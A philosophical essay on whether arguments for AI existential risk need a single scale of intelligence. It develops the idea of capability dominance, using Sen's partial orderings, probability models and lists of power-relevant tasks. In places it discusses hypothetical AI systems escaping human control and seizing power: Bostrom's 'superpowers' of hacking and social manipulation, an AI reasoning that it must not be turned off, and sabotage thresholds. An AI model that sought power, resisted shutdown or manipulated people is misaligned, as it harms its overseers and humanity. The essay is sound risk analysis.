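# Capability dominance instead of a single measure of intelligence in arguments for AI risk

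## The risk argument, the objection to the word "intelligence", and the reply that no single number is needed

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Writers on the subject call a danger of this size an existential risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* divides the classic argument into two steps. First, AI systems surpass human intelligence, and from that point people can no longer control the development of AI or predict it well. Second, after that, there is a significant probability of massive harm.

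People seem to have reason to expect a loss of control if an AI system is "more intelligent" than they are, but no obvious reason if it is merely different or better at chess. Critics object that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning, because intelligence is not a single quantity like mass. Some defenders reply that their argument never needed such a quantity. They hold that it is enough for a system to do better than humans at every task that matters for gaining and keeping power.

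### Two premises and one ambiguous word

A compact statement of the argument comes from two of its critics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

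They call the first premise the singularity claim, since "singularity" is a common name for the arrival of superintelligent AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than people at all such activities would design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

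The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately bizarre examples include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. The argument needs this premise because, if great intelligence always brought good values with it, a superintelligent system beyond human control would be no threat.

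Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but they argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, a fault called equivocation. For example, "Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feather is dark" has true premises and a false conclusion, because "light" refers to weight in the first premise and colour in the second.

The singularity claim is true, they argue, only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. A mind with general intelligence can step back from its current task, ask what matters in a new situation and reconsider its goals. The orthogonality thesis is true only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to an end that someone else has set. Classical decision theory and the standard model of AI both use this narrower notion. The designer supplies an objective and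 the system optimises for it, and the objective stays the same however good the optimiser becomes. The premises therefore concern different things, and the conclusion doesn't follow. In their view, treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't solve the problem, because orthogonality would then hold for instrumental intelligence, while the loss of control comes from general intelligence as a whole.

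Müller and Cannon first consider whether both premises could use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them and act on the change. An intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do the same, so the claim that it could have any goal at all would need substantial new arguments.

Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Chess and Go programs already have this at a superhuman level, but they threaten nobody because they deal only with the game on the board. The imaginary chess computer in the risk literature becomes dangerous only when it works out that electricity, more hardware and the absence of opponents would all help it win. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and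 may give up a battle to win the war. There is no obvious reason why a system that can reason like the general could not also ask whether its goal is worth having. If an improved version of the Go program AlphaGo can supposedly think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," it can presumably also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon consider two further ways to defend the risk argument. One is that no goal may be better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is that an AI system could see what is right but have no motive to do it. Each defence adds an assumption, which Müller and Cannon ask its defenders to state and argue for. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, and others disagree with them. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument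 requires only instrumental intelligence.

### Kelly's complaint: many dimensions and no ladder

Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that no scale for measuring intelligence exists. This objection is separate from the equivocation charge, which would stand even if each of the two kinds of intelligence could be measured perfectly. Kelly writes that people imagine intelligence the way they think of loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius much further up, and a machine getting louder until it passes the end of the scale. He treats Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which graphs intelligence along one line, as the standard example of this view.

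Kelly objects to this picture by asking the reader to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Kelly argues that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. A pocket calculator excels only at arithmetic. On this view, minds are mixtures of many modes of thinking, so they cannot be placed on a single scale with machines one step above humans, and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

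The objection combines three claims. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. The second is the further inference that no mind can therefore be smarter than another in any clear sense. The third is Kelly's prediction that artificial minds will exceed people in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better." Kelly bases this prediction on an engineer's maxim, that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, and on industrial history. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outrun and outlift people, yet no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

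The prediction that no single entity will do everything better than humans is hard to reconcile with the charge of meaninglessness. Anyone who makes this prediction must already understand what it would mean for an entity to do everything better than humans.

### The reply from dominance

The defender needs only that comparison. The example below uses invented test scores, from 0 to 100, for three tasks: scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

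| | Research | Strategy | Persuasion | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 70 | 75 | 60 | 68.3 | 60 |
| System A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| System B | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 40 |

A capability profile lists the three task scores without combining them into a total. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The dominance is strict if it is better on every task, as system A's profile is compared with the human expert's. System B is better than the human at research and strategy but worse at persuasion, so neither profile dominates the other, and the two are incomparable. A ranking that may leave some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

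A scalar measure, by contrast, ranks every system by a single number. Reducing a profile to one number requires choosing an aggregation rule, such as taking the average or the lowest score. System A ranks above the human under either rule, but system B ranks above the human by average and below by lowest score.

The reply is to replace "superintelligent" in the first premise with "better than humans at every task that matters for gaining and keeping power". Kelly's many dimensions then become separate points of comparison, and skills such as research and persuasion don't have to be combined into a single score. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post written in answer to Kelly, illustrates this with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, hit accurately and hit with power. These are different skills, but every major league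 centre fielder is far better than its author at each of them, and so vastly better at the position.

The idea is much older than the dispute with Kelly. Good's 1965 definition, which Müller and Cannon quote, requires a machine to be far better than even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" people engage in. It compares the machine with people across intellectual activities, without using a single scale. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do many things that no individual can. Bostrom's reasons were that they are not intellects and that they perform much worse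 than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book similarly defines a superintelligence as one that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

Kelly's objection holds for the graph but not for the definitions. The definitions don't quite describe dominance, though. "Practically every" and "virtually all" allow exceptions without specifying which fields, while "much" and "greatly" require a margin that dominance does not. The orthogonality thesis is still stated in terms of levels of intelligence, with intelligence as an axis. Müller and Cannon themselves doubt that intelligence can be placed on a single dimension.

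Häggström comes closest to the exact notion of capability dominance. He writes in a footnote that intelligence is multidimensional, and that increasing an agent's intelligence means raising it on one or more dimensions without lowering it on any other. This applies dominance to two versions of the same agent, whereas the risk argument would apply it to a machine and a human.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats the objection more lightly, also in a footnote. Carlsmith grants that intelligence is "highly multi-dimensional", but replies that the quality of a house is too, and a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. Readers who dislike the word can substitute "cognitive abilities" such as planning, learning and remembering, and Carlsmith's own first premise is stated in terms of outperforming the best humans on tasks that confer power. The house example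 is weaker than the baseball one, because a mansion costs more to heat and takes longer to clean, so it does not dominate the shack on every count. People prefer the mansion because they judge that its advantages outweigh its drawbacks, which is an informal aggregation rule. Someone who argues from dominance can use the example only after excluding heating and cleaning from the comparison.

### Supersized machines

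Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, a group of AI and policy researchers, parodied the complaint in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), dated 1 April, about three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper gives seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human being, each a caricature of an argument against superhuman AI.

Their second proof is meant to show that "human-level largeness" is meaningless. A machine might reach it by matching the average human's height, volume, weight, or logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many ways to measure largeness, and people who talk of supersized machines have not settled on one. Future machines, like today's, will therefore supposedly beat humans on some measures and lose to them on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

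The joke works because anyone can see that a cargo ship is larger than a person without choosing between height, volume and weight. Comparisons can therefore be meaningful even when there are many metrics. The number of metrics alone also doesn't imply mixed results, which rules out a careless version of Kelly's prediction.

Kelly's prediction that no machine will outperform people at everything they do still has some independent support. Height, volume and weight tend to rise together in big solid objects, largely because of geometry, but skill at research and skill at persuasion may or may not rise together in AI systems. Defining dominance cannot settle the question. Kelly's appeal to engineering trade-offs is some reason to expect that these skills will not rise together, though an analogy with cranes and lathes is weak evidence about software. Even the Princeton post, written against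 Kelly, allows that machines may lead on some aspects of intelligence and people on others for a long period. But the risk argument only requires machines to outperform people at the tasks that bear on power, which they could do while remaining worse at many others.

Size also has a handful of measurements that everyone accepts. A commenter on the Princeton post noted that people mostly know the component skills of a centre fielder, and asked whether anyone understands the components of intelligence as well. The parody contains no answer to this. Its use of infinitely many metrics also weakens the defender's case, because a person is better than a cargo ship at fitting through a doorway. If any measure can be included, the loser can always find one on which to win, so nothing dominates anything else.

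### The choices that come with the reply

A defender of the risk argument who replaces "more intelligent" with "better at every task that matters" has to say which tasks matter. Good included all intellectual activities, Bostrom the domains "of interest", and Carlsmith the tasks that give an agent significant power in the world. A short list is easier for a machine to satisfy, but it also gives critics more reason to suspect that the tasks were chosen to suit the machine. A list as long as Good's would include ethical reasoning, which raises Müller and Cannon's question of why a system so good at ethics would keep a terrible goal.

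The defender also has to say which person or group the machine must outscore. If the top row of the table stood for three specialists, each doing only their best task, with scores of 88, 92 and 85, System A would no longer dominate it. Good compared the machine with any individual, however clever, and Bostrom in 1998 compared it with the best human brains. Bostrom's 2014 book also discusses "superpowers", such as hacking and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Bostrom counts these skills as super only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

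Whether a machine counts as dominant also depends on whether it may tie on some tasks or must win on all of them, and by how much. It depends on how the tasks are scored too, because a test that ignores speed and cost may rank two capability profiles differently from one that counts them.

System B is incomparable with the human expert under the definition, so a defender who relies on dominance alone cannot conclude whether it is dangerous. The defender must also explain how a score of 40 in persuasion affects a system that scores 95 in research. The low score may be a bottleneck, a weakness that limits what the strong capabilities can achieve together. It may also be temporary because, according to the reading-group summary, an AI system with strong AI research skills might build the social skills it lacks.

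## How to compare systems task by task without adding up the scores

Economists were ranking things by several merits at once long before anyone ranked machines that way. In *The Standard of Living*, Amartya Sen (1985) asked how to compare two people's lives when a life can go well or badly in many respects. His simplest answer was that a life with more of some valued thing, and no less of any other, has the higher standard of living. Sen called this ranking the "dominance partial ordering". Economists call the same rule the Pareto principle when they apply it to the welfare levels of different people.

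Suppose one AI system has scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ on n tasks, and another has scores y₁, y₂, …, yₙ on the same tasks. Profile x dominates profile y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every task i and xᵢ > yᵢ for at least one.

The rule assumes that a higher score is always better. Lower error rates are better, so a tester can give fewer errors a higher score. Other traits are best at a middle value. For example, someone seeking power can take too many risks or too few, so "willingness to take risks" can't go on the list as it stands. The philosophers Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest scoring such traits by their closeness to the ideal amount.

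### A higher total under every set of weights

The usual way to turn a profile into one number is to give each task a weight, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. People who agree on all the scores may still disagree about the weights. Sometimes this makes no difference, because of the following fact:

> xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every task i exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ for every choice of weights w₁, …, wₙ that are zero or more.

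To prove this, first suppose that x scores at least as high as y on every task. Then each difference xᵢ − yᵢ is zero or more, and multiplying it by a nonnegative weight can't make it negative. The sum of these weighted differences therefore can't be negative either, so x's total is at least as high as y's. Now suppose instead that x's total is at least as high under every choice of weights. If research has a weight of 1 and every other task has a weight of 0, the totals are just the research scores, so x must score at least as high as y on research. The same argument works for each of the other tasks.

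A sharper version holds if every task must have a weight above zero. Profile x dominates y exactly when x has the higher total under every such set of weights. Any lead x has on a task raises its total relative to y's, but if x trails on any task, however slightly, a large enough weight on that task puts y ahead. Sen states the idea without a proof, saying that listing the things that matter means giving each a positive weight without specifying its size.

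In the invented example, system A leads the human expert by 20 points in research, 10 in strategy and 20 in persuasion, so every weighted average puts it between 10 and 20 points ahead. Two people who disagree about how much persuasion matters would still have to agree that A ranks higher.

The result also holds for any other rule under which raising a task score never lowers the overall score. Under such a rule, a dominating profile gets at least as high an overall score as the one it dominates. Taking the lowest score meets this condition, but a rule that penalises unevenness may not. Suppose the overall score is the average minus the gap between the best and worst scores. A system with 60 on each of two tasks gets 60, while a system with 60 and 90 gets 75 − 30 = 45, although it is at least as good at both. Anyone who measures capability this way has to explain why getting better at a task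 can make a system less capable.

The ranking of an incomparable pair depends on the weights. System B leads the expert by 25 points in research and 15 in strategy but trails by 20 in persuasion. B ranks higher with equal weights, but with weights of 0.2 for research, 0.2 for strategy and 0.6 for persuasion, B gets 61 and the expert gets 65. The ranking of any incomparable pair can be reversed this way, because each profile leads on some task and gets the higher total if that task has enough weight.

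Sen suggests a middle course between exact weights and none, which is to agree on a range for each weight. The narrower the ranges, the more pairs can be ranked. If everyone agrees that persuasion should have less than three sevenths of the total weight (about 43%), system B ranks above the expert however they divide the rest between research and strategy. If persuasion has more than five ninths (about 56%), the expert ranks above B. A defender of the risk argument could rank B above the expert by arguing for a modest limit on the weight of persuasion. The argument would then depend on weights, but it would need much less than a full index of intelligence.

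Economists still work with incomplete rankings. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies criteria that leave some pairs of options unranked because people disagree about how much inequality matters. Pandemic response is one application. The paper builds on multi-utility representation, which ranks one option above another only if every scoring function in a family does. Dominance is the case in which the family contains every weighted total of the task scores.

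### No common unit, and no amounts

*Value Driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis* (Argyris, 2023) divides ways of measuring welfare into aggregative and dominance-based approaches. Aggregative formulas can rank every population, but the results may depend heavily on which formula is used.

They also depend on units. Suppose a tester reports persuasion out of 1,000 instead of 100. The plain sum of B's scores becomes 95 + 90 + 400 = 585, and the expert's becomes 70 + 75 + 600 = 745. The expert has overtaken B, although nobody's persuasiveness has changed. The tester can correct for this by changing the weights, but must then decide how many points of research are worth one point of persuasion. Dominance doesn't require that decision, because it compares research only with research and persuasion only with persuasion. The scores could therefore be success rates on one task, judges' rankings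 on another and completion times on a third.

How much a score can tell anyone depends on its scale. Hedden and Nebel explain the standard types:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as a judge's ranking of essays from worst to best.
- An interval scale also gives meaning to differences. Celsius is an example, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero point is arbitrary.
- A ratio scale, such as mass or length, has a meaningful zero, so one thing can be twice as heavy or as long as another.

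Dominance requires only an ordinal scale for each task. The scores on each task can be rescaled differently without changing any dominance comparison, as long as their order within each task stays the same.

Dominance doesn't measure how much better one system is than another. A defender could capture the margin in Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" by stating a minimum lead for each task, but this requires scales on which the size of a difference is meaningful. Alternatively, a defender could require the system to beat 99% of human experts on each task, which needs only rankings.

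Showing that a system is "twice as capable" as a person is harder still, because it requires ratio scales, and even these may not give a single figure. If the system produces twice as much as the person on one task and 1.1 times as much on another, the ratio of their weighted totals can be anything from 1.1 to 2, depending on the weights. The weights make no difference only if the ratio is the same on every task.

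These difficulties might suggest that overall rankings are impossible, and a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to support this. Hedden and Nebel restate it for any concept with several dimensions, such as democracy, which depends on turnout, civil liberties and an independent judiciary, among other things. The theorem concerns dimensions that fall into at least two groups, where nobody can compare a score in one group with a score in another. It asks for a rule with these properties:

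- The rule ranks every pair consistently, whatever the scores, and looks only at the scores of the two things compared.
- Something that is higher on every dimension is higher overall.
- Tiny changes in scores don't cause sudden reversals.
- Changes of scale that preserve the information in the scores make no difference.

Khmelnitskaya proved that any such rule depends on only one group. If no two tasks had comparable scores, which system was more capable would always be judged by a single task, perhaps research.

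One way out is to stop requiring a ranking of every pair. Hedden and Nebel observe that this allows the dominance ranking, which they call the Strong Pareto Rule, under which x is at least as high as y overall only if it is at least as high on every dimension. But they think comparatives such as "more democratic" do rank every pair, so they instead reject the condition about changes of scale, arguing that the usual mathematical framework can't distinguish a change of units from a real change in the thing measured.

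If they are right, the theorem doesn't show that "more intelligent overall" is meaningless, so it doesn't help Kelly. The reply from dominance works whether or not they are right. A complete ranking may place system B above or below the expert, but it must place system A above the expert if it treats a higher score on every task as better overall.

### When an incomplete ranking is enough

Sen is comfortable leaving some pairs unranked, writing that "There is no great failure in the inability to babble." He expects dominance to settle many comparisons between the very rich and the very poor, or between a society's past and present after progress in every area. In these cases the gap is wide and one side is ahead in every respect. The risk argument is about the same kind of gap, between humans and a system far more capable than they are. Only that pair has to be ranked, so Kelly's octopus,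 parrot and squirrel can stay unranked.

An incomplete ranking can also be enough to make a choice. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats. He imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the killing of a thousand people, but not both. Ashraf may conclude, after careful thought, that neither choice is at least as good as the other. Both are still better than preventing neither, so he can reasonably choose either. Similarly, the donkey in the old story that can't tell which of two haystacks is better should eat from one of them rather than starve.

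The risk argument differs from these cases because it makes a prediction. If system B and a group of humans competed for control of a power grid, one side would end up with it, whether or not anyone could rank their profiles. Sen distinguishes incompleteness that remains after all the reasoning is done from tentative incompleteness, which more information could remove. For predicting who would win, B and the expert are only tentatively unranked. The missing information is how the abilities being scored combine in a contest, including whether weak persuasion would be a bottleneck.

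### How often one system dominates another

Dominance is a demanding condition. Suppose two systems are equally good, so that each has an even chance of leading on any task. Suppose also that there are no ties and that the results on different tasks are independent. The chance that a given system leads on all n tasks, and so dominates the other, is 1/2ⁿ. For six tasks this is 1/64. The chance that either system dominates the other is therefore 1/32, and the chance that they are incomparable is 31/32.

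A system that leads on one task may well lead on others, for instance because it had more training. A simple model treats the gap between the systems on each task as the sum of a part shared by all tasks and a part specific to that task. If all the parts are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on zero, the gaps on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

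The first system leads on every task if its shared advantage is larger than each of its n task-specific disadvantages. These n + 1 quantities are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The probability of dominance is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 1/7 for six tasks.

Finally, suppose that one system really is better, and that its average lead on each task is one standard deviation of the gap between the systems. It then leads on any given task with probability 0.84. If the gaps are independent, it leads on all six tasks with probability 0.84⁶, or about 0.35.

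| Average lead on each task | Correlation between gaps | Dominates on 6 tasks | Dominates on 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

These figures follow from the assumptions and don't describe any real system. How far AI capabilities rise together has to be measured. Under these assumptions, a system with an independent lead of one standard deviation would typically lose about three of twenty tasks. Losing a few tasks on a long list is therefore weak evidence against a large general lead, and a critic who points to three losses out of twenty has shown only that the system doesn't dominate.

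Winning all twenty would be much stronger evidence, though it proves less when the tests largely measure the same ability. If the gaps are independent, a system with a lead of one standard deviation is about 33,000 times as likely to win all twenty as a system with no average lead. If the gaps have a correlation of 0.5, it is only about seven times as likely, because a system with no average lead would still win all twenty in one of every 21 comparisons.

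### Splitting tasks and merging them

The number of tasks depends partly on how finely someone divides them. Suppose a critic splits persuasion into written argument and face-to-face negotiation. System A's score of 80 might be the average of 95 for writing and 65 for negotiation, while the expert's 60 is the average of 50 and 70. A now loses to the expert at negotiation, so it no longer dominates, although neither has changed.

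Sen faced the same problem with the standard of living. The list of things a person does and is may be infinite, partly because they can always be subdivided. He concluded that choosing the list is already a judgement about what is valuable. A critic of a dominance claim can keep splitting tasks until the human does better at one of them. A defender can merge tasks until the machine does better at all of them, but if only one task is left, dominance is the same as ranking by a scalar measure.

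Every task score already combines many results. A persuasion score of 80 summarises many conversations, which somebody selected and weighted. A dominance comparison avoids adding research scores to persuasion scores, but it still combines the different parts of persuasion. Kelly's objection to a single scale could therefore apply to each task too, though it would be weaker there, since people find it easier to agree on what makes someone a better negotiator than on what makes someone more intelligent.

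However the tester splits a task, a system that is behind on the whole task will be behind on at least one part. This holds as long as the tester calculates both competitors' task scores from the parts by the same rule, and a higher score on a part never lowers the task score. Under these conditions, a system at least as good on every part would be at least as good on the whole task. System B scores 40 for persuasion against the expert's 60, so it must score lower than the expert on at least one part of persuasion.

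If the competitors' scores come from different mixtures of easy and hard cases, the same-rule condition fails and splitting the task can create dominance. Suppose a system succeeds in 9 of 10 easy negotiations and 36 of 90 hard ones, while a person succeeds in 72 of 90 easy negotiations and 3 of 10 hard ones. Overall, the person succeeds in 75 of 100 negotiations and the system in only 45. Yet the system leads by 90% to 80% on easy cases and by 40% to 30% on hard ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Evaluators can avoid it by giving both competitors the same cases or by weighting the cases in the same way for both.

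An exact tie is a smaller exception. If the score for a task is the lowest score on any of its parts, two systems can tie on the task while one of them is better on a part that doesn't determine the score. Splitting the task into its parts then reveals that advantage. This can't happen if the score is a weighted average with positive weights, because any advantage on a part raises the average.

### With every possible environment on the list, nothing dominates

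One way to avoid arguments about which tasks belong on the list would be to include them all, and a branch of AI theory does almost that. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an idealised agent that acts in an unknown environment and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a positive weight, and acts to maximise its expected reward across the weighted mixture. Each environment corresponds to a task, and the expected reward in it corresponds to a score.

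Marcus Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that an agent of this kind is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent dominates it. A dominating agent would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so its weighted total would be higher. That is impossible because the original agent already has the highest possible total.

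Pareto optimality over all computable environments does not show that an agent is excellent, because every agent has it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for policies, which are complete rules for what to do after any sequence of events. No policy dominates any other across these environments, so even the policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal.

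In their proof, they take any policy, however foolish, and suppose that a cleverer one dominates it. At some point the two policies must respond to the same history with different actions. Leike and Hutter then construct what they call a "buddy environment" for the foolish policy, which reproduces that history. The agent then receives the maximum reward for ever if it does what the foolish policy would do next, and nothing for ever if it does anything else. The foolish policy scores higher in this environment, so the clever one doesn't dominate it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the theorem to policies that choose some of their actions at random.

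The buddy environment is the mathematical counterpart of the doorway that a person fits through better than a cargo ship. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more practical example. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would take its passengers home safely, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Neither system dominates the other, so comparing them by dominance doesn't help a passenger choose between the cars.

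Going back to a single measure of intelligence still leaves the ranking dependent on the weights. The Legg-Hutter measure adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Leike and Hutter show that a suitable choice pushes the score of a given AIXI agent close to zero while other agents score close to the maximum. Another choice puts the policy of doing nothing very close to the maximum. As with system B and the expert, but now across infinitely many environments, the weights decide the order when no agent dominates another.

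A useful dominance claim therefore needs a restricted list of tasks. Restricting the list to simple environments would not exclude buddy environments, which Leike and Hutter point out need only a finite number of states, so the list has to exclude them by subject. Someone arguing about power has a good reason to do so, because a world that gives endless reward for one arbitrary action has no bearing on who controls factories, armies or computer networks. Negotiation is much harder to exclude on those grounds. Sen notes that critics of the Pareto principle, himself among them, had never disputed the dominance reasoning, only the list of things it compared.

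## How to choose the strategically relevant tasks

Three published lists of the tasks that bear on power have only two tasks in common.

### Three lists

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the best-known list. Bostrom doubted that a general score would help. If somebody established that a future AI system had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what the system could do. He listed tasks instead, and used the word "superpower" for very great skill at any one of them. *Superintelligence 8* gives the six, with the use that each would have for a system trying to take control of the world:

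- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: escaping human control and winning people's support.
- Hacking: escaping human control and stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: making money to spend on taking over the world.

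Carlsmith defines an AI system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans on "some set of tasks" that, when performed at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. The examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, as long as they can do the tasks almost entirely without people.

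The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The post counts the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen as strategic. These include at least predicting the world (especially people), social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and planning and acquiring resources over several years.

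| Task | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy or long-range planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scientific or technological research | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI research | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Making money or acquiring resources | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicting events and people | Within other tasks | No | Yes |
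| Physical work | No | No | No |

The lists differ partly because the writers imagined different scenarios. Bostrom pictured a system that starts as software under its makers' control, so two of the six tasks are useful for escaping. The forum author pictured a leader who can get other people to do the research and the hacking. Carlsmith treats acting on goals as separate from skill. Besides advanced capabilities, he requires that the system make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that it understand what gaining power would allow it to do. None of the lists includes moral reasoning, which will matter for Müller and Cannon's objection.

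Some entries also overlap. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, points out that hacking and social manipulation both partly consist of prediction, applied to computer networks and to people respectively. A list with separate entries for prediction, hacking and persuasion therefore counts some of the same ability three times. This can't change which system dominates, but it makes leading on every entry look more impressive than it is.

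Benthall also shortens the list drastically, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires only the tasks involved in increasing intelligence. That may be right about an explosion, but the other tasks could still matter for power, since a system could gain a great deal of it by persuasion or hacking without improving itself. The right list therefore depends on whether the argument is about an intelligence explosion or about gaining power.

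### Every task, or enough of them

"Better than humans at the tasks that matter" can mean either that the system beats humans at every task on the list or that it beats them at some set of tasks that is enough to give it power.

System B, from the invented example, fails the test of beating the human expert at every task because it is worse at persuasion. But it dominates the expert on research and strategy alone. If superiority at those two tasks is enough to gain power, whatever the persuasion score, system B passes the test of beating the expert at the strategically relevant tasks.

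If a list of tasks includes a set on which winning is enough for power, a system that wins on the whole list also wins on that set. But a system can win on that set without winning on the whole list.

The stronger claim is useful in argument because people don't have to agree on which capabilities are enough for power. Suppose one person thinks that strategy and hacking together are enough, and another thinks that it takes research and persuasion. Both have to accept that a system superior at all four has enough. Similarly, people comparing profiles by dominance don't have to agree on the weights. But fewer systems meet the stronger condition, and they probably arrive later. A government that waited for a system superior at every task on the list could overlook one that already had enough capabilities for power.

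Carlsmith's claim is about some set of tasks that give "significant power", which is much less than the power to overcome everyone else. This condition errs on the side of being necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and Carlsmith acknowledges that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even collectively. The argument therefore needs other premises, including that some systems will seek power and that this power-seeking will grow until nearly all humans have lost their power.

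Carlsmith has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. One reason to share this doubt is that if strategy and hacking are enough, and research and persuasion are also enough, then none of the four tasks is necessary. An accurate threshold would have to list every sufficient combination. In a chapter on the many possible routes to an AI catastrophe, Sotala similarly argues that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between today's narrower systems and full superintelligence.

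### Separate thresholds in a company's safety policy

Companies that have to decide when to add safeguards don't wait for a system to be superior at everything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the voluntary framework of the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has four thresholds:

- Known kinds of weapon: the system can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
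- New kinds of weapon: the system can significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.
- Sabotage: people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has moderate skill at working alone and at deception.
- Automated research: the system can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself.

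Each threshold has its own safeguards, which apply even if a system crosses only that threshold. For automated research, for example, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. A separate column recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the first version of the policy went further and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

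Of these thresholds, only the one for automated research involves a comparison with the best people. The others concern help given to people or the trust people place in the system, so a system could cross each of them without outperforming the best human at anything. The thresholds are therefore not a list of tasks on which a machine has to beat humans. Crossing one is a reason for precautions but doesn't show that the system could take control.

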